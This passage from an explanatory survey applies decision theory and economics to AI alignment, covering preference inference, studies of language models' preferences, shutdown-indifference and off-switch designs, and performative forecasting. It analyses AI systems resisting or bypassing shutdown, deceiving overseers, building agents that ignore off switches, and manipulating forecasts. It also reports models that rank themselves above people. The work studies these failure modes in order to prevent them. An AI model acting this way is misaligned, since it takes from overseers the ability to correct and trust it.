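- Boltzmann rationality: the person takes action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the most reward they can expect after taking a. Better actions are more likely, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.
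- Maximal causal entropy: the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

Economists who estimate models of choice face the same difficulty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls identification their defining challenge, meaning whether data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well. Some ambiguity, such as the scale of the rewards, is harmless, but ambiguity about whether a choice reflects a goal or a mistake is much more serious.

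### Goals and irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer who knows the person's policy π perfectly looks for pairs with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, its regret would be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

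Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not help. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose Alice says she wants to save money, but she buys a lottery ticket every Friday. Three very simple readings fit everything she does:

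| Reading | What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | To do exactly what she does in every situation | She takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | To avoid doing what she does | She takes the action with the lowest reward |
| No goal | Nothing, since every action earns zero | She follows a fixed rule whatever the reward |

In any pair that explains Alice, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy. The program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy. Each of the three readings in the table adds only a few lines to that shortest program, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

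Most people would say that Alice wants to save but overrates small chances. This explanation has to specify how much she overrates them and in which situations, and her policy does not determine how much of her behaviour comes from bias and how much from preference. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such explanations are therefore longer than the ones in the table. They point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people change their minds about whether their own choices were rational. Even if selecting for simplicity did lead to the sensible explanation, it could not distinguish that explanation from one with both the planner and the reward function reversed.

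The argument holds only for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, as they are in ordinary languages. More observation would not help, because the observer already knows what Alice would do in every situation.

People nevertheless infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from behaviour alone, such as what counts as a reasonable mistake. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would suffice. Samuelson's assumption that people choose rationally is one candidate. It is often acceptable, but it implies that anyone who fails to reach an achievable goal wanted to fail.

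### Mistaken assumptions about the chooser

If a machine has to assume something about how people choose, it matters how wrong the assumption can be. Skalse and Abate answered this for the three standard models. They asked when a machine with unlimited data would learn a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, and when it would learn one that ranks every policy correctly:

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
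|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and the ranking is unrecoverable even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the best actions are still the most likely | A wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

The Boltzmann model tolerates mistakes much better than the optimality model because it can treat many kinds of mistake as noise. It fails when the mistake is the most common action. If Alice buys a lottery ticket every Friday, a machine using this model would infer that she wants lottery tickets, even if buying them is a mistake.

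All of the models infer the wrong values if they assume the wrong discount rate. Suppose Alice could have a holiday now, worth 10 to her, but saves for a year to buy a boat worth 12. If a year's delay multiplies value by 0.9, the boat is worth 10.8 today, so she saves. A machine that assumes a factor of 0.5 will infer that the boat is worth more than 20. It might then buy her the boat when she would prefer a cruise worth 15.

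The models are equally sensitive to mistakes about how actions change the world. If someone walks into a glass door and the machine assumes she knew it was there, it may infer that she likes hitting glass. These results count any departure from the best policies as a failure, even though a small error in the discount rate might do only slight harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces exact agreement with a distance and characterises how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error passes a given threshold.

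There is a partial remedy for false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a person who compares short stretches of behaviour, such as a few moves of a chess game. They score each stretch as

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(s_T),

where r is the reward for each step and V(s_T) is how well the person expects things to go from the final state. Someone who cares only about winning will usually prefer moves that capture the opponent's queen. A method that leaves out V will infer that she values capturing queens, while this one can attribute the preference to her expectations. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, any r and V that fit her choices between stretches will include the right r, even if her expectations are wrong. But the axioms require her choices to follow from one reward function and one consistent picture of the future. They deal with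 false beliefs and leave the problem of irrational planning untouched.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the assumptions that people approximately maximise a utility function and that aligning a machine with someone means satisfying their preferences. A person's preferences change and conflict across contexts, so it is unclear what satisfying them would mean for a system that acts in many areas of life. The paper suggests building tools whose preferences are coherent only locally, with no utility function to represent them overall. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticises the fine-tuning of language models for treating people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

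This criticism is strongest against a general-purpose assistant. A flight-booking program may need only a traveller's fairly stable preferences about price and departure time. Assistance games also depend on a model of how people choose.

### How goal-directed is a system?

It is easier to ask how well a particular goal explains a system's behaviour than to ask which goal the system has. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of the system's behaviour. One assumes that the system acts at random, and the other that it pursues a given utility function with some level of competence but is otherwise as random as possible.

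For a single decision with k possible actions,

MEG = max_β E[log π_β(a) − log(1/k)],

where π_β(a) is the probability that the second prediction gives to the action the system takes, and β is the competence that makes this prediction as accurate as possible. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also has an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, so its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing gets log ½ ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two actions.

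Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but the measure avoids this problem because it scores behaviour against a particular utility function or a limited class of them. A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores zero for wanting cheese. The same mouse would score 0.69 for wanting to be on the left, so someone still has to decide which goals to consider. A system also scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

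A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because perfect avoidance is as predictable as perfect pursuit. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational reading again. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving a negative sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance would separate avoidance from pursuit. That convention amounts to a normative assumption, though hardly anyone would object to it.

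### Inferring beliefs from a known goal

If we know an agent's goal, its behaviour can reveal a lot about its beliefs. Suppose Alice is a doctor who wants to cure as many patients as possible. Patients with disease 1 respond only to drug A, with probability q, and patients with disease 2 always respond to drug B and never to A. Alice can't tell which disease a patient has, but we tell her that a share α of patients have disease 1. Giving every patient drug A would cure an expected share αq, and giving every patient drug B would cure 1 − α. If she switches from B to A when α passes 0.625, she is acting as if 0.625q = 0.375, which means q = 0.6.

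This only works because we know what she wants. If she thought that drug A always worked but cared only 60% as much about curing disease 1, she would switch at the same point.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turned this idea into a general theorem. Their agent has a known utility function and faces many changes to its environment, such as a variable being set to a fixed value or an observation being hidden, and it knows which change has occurred. If the agent always chooses optimally, then in almost all such problems its choices determine the complete causal structure behind its utility, including the probabilities of variables it never observes. If its regret is at most δ, its choices determine an approximate version, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The proof mixes the changes in varying proportions, finds where the agent switches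 actions, and solves an equation like Alice's at each switch.

The result implies that an agent must have learned how its environment works to be robust to many changes. But the theorem applies only to agents that perform well under a very large set of changes, and it assumes that an agent's decisions do not affect the variables on which its utility depends. Richens and Everitt expect that this assumption can be removed. Levine points out that the theorem also does not show how the agent represents its model internally, or whether it has a separate model at all.

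*General agents contain world models* (2025) deals with agents that act over many steps and accept goals from outside. Suppose we want to know how likely an action is to open a stuck door. We give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then open the door at most 30 times in 100 attempts, or press a blue button and then open it more than 30 times. Its first move shows which result it expects to be easier. We can estimate the door's probability of opening by changing the number 30 until the agent switches buttons. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of attempts.

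Later work relaxes the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. General agents are better at some tasks than others, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) certifies their knowledge one transition at a time.

If we can't choose the agent's goals or test it in many environments, we can predict much less. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides the agent's behaviour and derive bounds on what it might do in settings where nobody has observed it. These theoretical bounds limit how precisely we can predict the agent from its behaviour alone.

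### Language models' stated choices

Language models can answer thousands of questions that would exhaust a human subject, which makes them convenient for testing theories of choice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred, answering only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then modelled the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that a model prefers x to y with probability

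Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

These utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences in less than 1% of randomly selected triples of outcomes, whereas random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Some of the fitted values were alarming, including some that ranked the models themselves above people.

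Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign of more complete preferences. Decisiveness is weak evidence of completeness, however, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" cannot report a preference gap. To detect gaps, researchers would need a small-improvement test like the one with the egg and the wedding album. The study also relies mainly on stated preferences, since the models generally do not receive the outcomes they say they prefer.

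### Choices that models have to carry out

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 10 or 20 words. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, and in a third, which of two professional tasks to start. The researchers stopped the professional tasks after 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save money, but the models did not know this when they chose.

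The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting Roman numerals, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, and the difference was larger in more capable models. Nearly every model's favourite questions were those the researchers had designed to elicit what models write when they can write anything. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that they would choose an otherwise similar question instead about six times out of seven. As in the earlier study, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles among them.

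These choices have consequences, but it's unclear how much they matter to a model. People in economics experiments choose carefully because their choices determine how much money they receive. Wang and colleagues assume that having to do the chosen task plays the same role for a model. A simpler explanation for some of the results is that models pick prompts resembling text they are likely to produce, and nothing is at stake for them. Several models also strongly favoured the option in a particular position, first or second, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically.

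Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as policies and lives saved in different countries. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they promised that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other models compared the results in pairs, with no information about which outcome was attached to each.

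| Prompt expected to produce better work | Compared with | Share of comparisons won | Clear effects among 28 model–task pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Appeal for strong effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The appeal for effort shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect it. When success would fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for a competition with no stated cause, so they were not simply ignoring every promise as fictional. The text about funding could affect quality, but the models' rankings of outcomes did not predict when it would. A utility function that predicts a model's answers to "which would you prefer?" may therefore be of little use in predicting what the model will try to achieve.

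### Inconsistent choices

Other studies found that a model's preferences depend on how researchers ask about them. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models were nearly perfect at rejecting investments that were worse in both respects and at avoiding cyclical preferences, and all of them were averse to risk. But changing an option's position on the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a third investment that nobody should want could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These effects changed the order of preference mainly when two options were close in value.

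Buchanan and Foster measure completeness by the probability that a model answers with one of the labels on the menu. A model could score perfectly on this measure and still have many preference gaps.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, used a harder test, which checks whether answers to different questions agree. They gave six models a description of what a person wanted, then asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to find it as good as another. Suppose that, by a model's estimate, the person would pay up to $400 for one flight and $300 for another. If the first costs $250 and the second $200, the person gains $150 from the first and $100 from the second, so the second would have to be $50 cheaper to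 be equally attractive.

The models' answers to the two kinds of question disagreed widely, and averaging repeated answers did not remove the disagreement. No single utility function could reproduce both sets of answers. The models were judging what somebody else would want, so the result is not direct evidence about any preferences of their own. It is a serious problem for companies that want to rely on such judgments when choosing on a customer's behalf.

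Andrews summarises several other tests. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested models against the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations, though models that reasoned longer before answering did substantially better. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed that inconsistent models can be exploited in practice, using Dutch books against their probabilities and money pumps against their circular preferences. Chen and colleagues (2023), by contrast, gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods and found average efficiency scores above 0.997, higher than people's scores in similar experiments.

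These results differ partly because the studies hold different things constant. Models often rank options consistently when the form of the question stays the same, but less consistently when the wording, the order or the type of answer changes. Wen (2025) found that giving a model a role such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made it violate GARP considerably more often.

### Axioms as checks without an answer key

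Andrews, an economist, proposes using these theorems to evaluate and train AI systems. Unlike most evaluations, which need correct answers or human ratings, a consistency check needs only the system's responses to invented problems, so researchers can run it as often as they like.

Besides Afriat's theorem, he uses Bruno de Finetti's result that a set of probabilities is consistent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it. The penalty for inconsistent probabilities is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee for each dollar staked. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. A bettor who sells the model half of a $1 share in each outcome collects 60 cents and pays out 50 cents whatever the weather, so the penalty is 0.1. For choices between goods, the penalty is 1 minus the efficiency index, which would be 0.5 for the fruit buyer. A third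 theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, tests beliefs and preferences together.

Because these theorems give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, a model that passes fully meets the relevant standard of rationality on those responses, and some utility function or set of probabilities accounts for all of them. But many different utility functions may fit, and the test may have been easy to pass. A program that always spends half its budget on each good satisfies GARP, although its designer may have written that rule without any goal in mind. The high scores that Chen and colleagues report come from choices between only two goods with a fairly small number of budgets, and Andrews suggests that richer problems would be more demanding.

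An agent can also fail the test without making a mistake. The fruit buyer might want more apples and more oranges but have a preference gap between the two. In that case, it preferred no other affordable bundle to the one it bought on each day, yet its choices violated GARP. Training a system to satisfy GARP could therefore remove the preference gaps that Thornley wants to create for safe shutdown.

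Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible beliefs and goals. He intends his penalties to supplement other training, since on their own they would make a system more consistently pursue whatever objective it already had.

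## Mechanism design for honest and correctable agents

Researchers who cannot infer an agent's goals from its behaviour might still arrange its incentives so that honesty and obedience serve those goals. Mechanism design takes this approach, treating the players' preferences as given and choosing the rules, as in the second-price auction.

### Designing the player as well as the game

An AI developer has powers that an auctioneer lacks. An auctioneer must offer terms good enough to attract bidders, and any payments to them cost real money. A developer can write payments into the agent's utility function at no cost, and the agent cannot refuse to participate. The developer can also try to choose what the agent is uncertain about.

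An auctioneer can usually rely on the rules to hold because bidders can't rewrite them, but a capable agent might disable its off switch, deceive the person who scores its work, or build other agents that the rules don't cover. Training may also give the agent a utility function the developer didn't intend. A proof that a design gives an agent good incentives therefore applies only if the developer can build the agent it describes and that agent can't escape the rules.

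### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined guarding against a dangerous AI system by placing explosives beside it and a person at the detonator. The system would then have a reason to seize the detonator. Armstrong proposed correcting its utility function so that it expected the same utility whether or not the explosives went off. Designers could add this correction without understanding the system's goals.

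Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied this idea to the shutdown problem. In their model, the agent takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. They want to combine these into a single function that meets five requirements:

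1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious approach is to apply U_S after a press and U_N otherwise. If U_S offers too little, the agent will try to prevent a press, and if it offers too much, the agent will try to cause one. A fixed adjustment would not last, because an agent that won the lottery would suddenly have more to lose by shutting down. Soares and colleagues therefore add a payment to U_S that depends on the agent's first action, a:

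f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 2 if it shuts down. The design adds 10 − 2 = 8 to the utility of shutting down, so both outcomes are worth 10. The agent will therefore not give up anything to change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. After a press, nothing the agent does can change the added amount, so it maximises U_S and shuts down. The design meets the first requirement and, on one reading, the fifth.

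It fails the fourth. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey shutdown commands would cost it 0.01 in normal operation:

| Software | Value if running | Value if shut down | Payment | Total if shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey | 9.99 | 2 | 7.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines do not obey | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores shutdown commands because the payment makes up for any damage the machines would do after the shutdown button is pressed. A LessWrong page also called *utility indifference* describes a similar flaw that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found, and includes the general warning "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

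The design also fails the second and third requirements, although it prevents the agent from giving up value to change the chance of a press. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the design raises the value of a press to match. The agent now expects 10 either way, so it builds the arm. If an arm already existed that pressed the button after heads, the agent would remove it. An agent that could not reach its own button might do something destructive after every setback so that people would press it.

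*Indifference utility functions*, a later note by Armstrong, changes the comparison by supposing that the button has a small chance of failing and basing the payment on what the agent would expect if someone pressed the button and nothing happened. With the arm in place, a press means tails, so carrying on after a failed press is worth nothing. The arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, no better than watching. An agent with this utility function acts as though the button never works, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call "effective disbelief" in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. The agent won't fight over the button, but it also won't use any resources to maintain it.

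The timing of the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a simple version that compensates the agent only for what it expects once it is within reach of the button. If the agent can gain slightly by never getting there, perhaps by reusing the button's parts, it will avoid the button. Keeping the agent exactly indifferent at every moment creates another problem, because its preferences then often don't determine what it does. Telling it to defer to people whenever it is indifferent would make it defer almost all the time, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent.

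Armstrong and others published several versions of indifference between 2010 and 2020, but none met all five requirements. Thornley now pursues a similar aim with POST, which uses gaps in the agent's preferences instead of compensatory rewards.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple assistance game that relies on the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants and gives the robot no extra reward. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

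Suppose the robot thinks its action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to Alice. If it acts at once, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1. If it waits, Alice will allow the action when it is worth +10 and switch the robot off otherwise, so it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The robot therefore wants the off switch to work. In general, its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the action's value to the human and π(U) is the probability that the human allows it. Here Δ = 5 − 1 = 4.

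Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human allows exactly those actions that are good for her, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This resembles a standard theorem, proved by I. J. Good among others, that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser expect to do worse. The robot benefits from waiting because Alice's decision depends on what she wants. If she allowed actions at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the robot would act at once.

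### When deference disappears

If Alice makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 9e. The robot still waits unless she is wrong more than 44% of the time. But if it is 95% sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.1 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.9e, so it bypasses her if she is wrong just over 4% of the time. People sometimes want a robot to do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance a designer has to find, since a robot that is too certain may not defer to an irrational human, while one that is too uncertain keeps asking and is of little use.

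Benavoli and colleagues criticise that analysis for modelling an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility. They model the interaction as a signalling game, in which the human's stated preferences are messages, and assume that she reasons as well as her limited abilities allow. Under these assumptions, they prove that the robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility. They also prove that she gains nothing by lying to it.

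A robot may also bypass a perfectly rational human because each of them knows something the other does not. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files. Alice knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for both of them:

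| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, Alice should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. Their expected payoff is then 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern.

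If Alice knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant loses nothing by always deferring to her. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving Alice more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often, unless she then knows everything it knows. Limited communication between them can have the same effect.

Deference can also fail if the programmers make the robot uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

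Carey gives a numerical version. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the system value the −50 outcome at +54. A system with this error takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, so the −50 outcome occurs in 5% of cases. This lowers the human's expected value by 2.5, more than the human can gain in the other cases. An off switch that the system may ignore does not help, because the faulty system would ignore it. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the human's expected value is 0.9, but only as long as the system cannot find a way around the switch. People want an off switch mainly for cases in which the design has gone wrong, and in those cases the theorem's assumptions are least likely to hold.

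*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons for doubt. The first is that an agent might not value learning. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should doubt that it will always update this way, and may rationally turn down free information. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case may also prefer not to learn.

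People also send misleading signals. In Neth's example, a robot called Rob can book Alice a hotel, whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, she accepts 90% of the time and the bookings she accepts are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. Alice could easily be that unreliable, since people misspeak, lie and deceive themselves.

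Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer if it could then do as it liked. The theorem about information supports listening to her, but deferring to her also means giving up the option to overrule her. Listening and deferring are equivalent in the original game only because Alice is never wrong.

Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably ignore Alice when she is probably mistaken, if Rob started with sensible beliefs about what she wants. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, and giving a robot the right initial beliefs may be just as hard. The game shows why uncertainty can make an agent willing to accept correction, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that willingness without strong assumptions about the agent and the human.

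Assistance games are still an active area of research. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that a system called AssistanceZero learned to help people in Minecraft, where there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The paper sets aside preference learning in its own model and examines when an AI system should use limited human attention.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

An AI system that only makes forecasts might be safer than one that acts, as long as it reports what it believes. Economists and statisticians use scoring rules to evaluate forecasts against what happens. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability always maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if any other report gives a lower expected score. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.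 If Alice thinks the chance of rain is 0.7, her expected score is −0.61 if she reports 0.7, −0.69 if she reports 0.5, and −0.76 if she reports 0.9.

The guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. A strictly proper rule also gives a higher score, on average, when the outcome is easier to predict, so a forecaster with influence can raise its expected score by making the world more predictable.

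Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study such forecasts, which they call performative. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system announces a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The true probability then becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

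A forecast is honest if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. In this example, the honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the logarithmic rule, however, the system scores highest by announcing about 97%, which raises the true probability to about 94%. That forecast is inaccurate, and it very probably destroys the bank.

Changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which only one forecast is honest and a different forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In their simulations with another common scoring rule, errors of more than 5 to 10% were frequent.

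There are partial repairs. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a suitable scoring rule can make the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer likes. No rule can do this for three or more outcomes. The alternative is to change how the forecaster learns. For example, a system can settle on an honest forecast if it is repeatedly retrained on the results of its earlier forecasts and the training gives it no credit for influencing those results. Prediction markets can also produce honest or nearly honest forecasts. But an honest forecast can still be harmful. Several different forecasts of a bank run can each be honest, including a 90% forecast that itself makes the run 90% likely.

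### Forecasts that guide a choice

If a forecast affects the world only through somebody's decision, the decision-maker can ask for a separate forecast for each option. But this gives the forecaster a new way to cheat. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that ordinary scoring rules fail here because the decision-maker carries out only one option, so nobody learns whether the forecasts for the others were right.

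In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) recounts an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Suppose Alice can launch one of two products. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second 25%. Bob, who knows this, earns the logarithmic score for the product she launches. If he is honest, she launches the first and his expected score is −0.69. If he says the first has only a 20% chance, she launches the second and his expected score is −0.56, because its failure is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if Alice always takes the option that looks best.

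One remedy is for Alice to choose at random, giving every option some chance. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that she can then obtain honest forecasts, but she must be willing to take even terrible options occasionally. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that Alice can instead let the expert choose and pay him in proportion to how good the result is for her. If Bob received 1% of the profit, he would launch the first product. This works well for a company that cares only about profit. To use it with a powerful AI system, Alice would have to write down how much she valued every possible result, which forecasts were supposed to let her avoid. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) covers the case where the expert has a personal stake in the decision.

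Hudson's own remedy is to use at least two forecasters and pay each for being more accurate than the others. Forecaster i receives

s(pᵢ, o) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ s(pⱼ, o),

where s is a strictly proper rule, o is the outcome, n is the number of forecasters, and the sum covers all the others. Alice believes the more favourable forecast for each product and then launches the one that looks better.

Suppose Bob says that the first product has a 20% chance of success and Carol honestly says 50%. Alice believes Carol and launches it. Bob's logarithmic score is −0.92 on average and Carol's is −0.69, so Bob loses 0.22 and Carol gains 0.22. If both had said 20%, Alice would have launched the second product, and each would have earned zero. Carol therefore does better by telling the truth. Neither gains by steering Alice towards a predictable product, because this raises both scores equally.

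Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, Alice chooses her best option and receives honest forecasts about it. Among rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of competition, in which the payments always add up to the same amount, can achieve this. The main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In experiments with eight actions and eight outcomes, neural networks trained on the ordinary score learned to manipulate the decision, while those trained on the competitive score did not. Competitive training also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. This line of work is active but far from practical use, and Hudson wants to extend the theory to forecasters with different information and test it on real data.

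### Employees and incomplete contracts

Principal-agent theory studies how an employer should pay a worker whose effort or knowledge the employer can't observe. The standard model assumes the worker has a known utility function, a cost of effort and another job available, and derives the employer's best contract. Nobody can foresee everything a contract should cover, so the theory of incomplete contracts studies who should decide what to do when the contract doesn't specify it.

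In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared a reward function to an incomplete contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid breaking a vase in its path, whereas a human worker would walk around the vase even if the contract did not mention it. They argued that contracts between people work because law and shared norms fill the gaps, and that AI systems will need something similar. They did not prove a theorem about how to provide it.

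In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the principal-agent literature for lessons about AI risk. They found that its models rarely include an agent much more capable than its employer, and that their conclusions depend heavily on particular assumptions. For example, the best contract for a salesperson depends on how much she dislikes effort and risk, whether she can resign, and whether a court will enforce the terms. An AI system may have no counterpart to any of these. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* compares a system that resists correction to an employee clever enough to prevent anyone from firing him. The comparison explains the danger well, but contract theory normally assumes the employer can end the contract. Assistance games depart even further from the theory, because they remove the conflict of interest between employer and worker and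 keep only the difference in what the two know.

### Market making between language models

Evan Hubinger proposed "AI safety via market making" in 2020. One model, the market maker, predicts what a person will believe about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model earns a reward for producing an argument that changes this prediction as much as possible. The person hears the argument, the market maker predicts again, and this repeats until no argument moves the prediction much. Hubinger hoped that a misleading argument would fail to change the prediction because the prediction would already account for the rebuttal. If the person can be persuaded of something false and no rebuttal changes their mind, the process may settle on the false belief.

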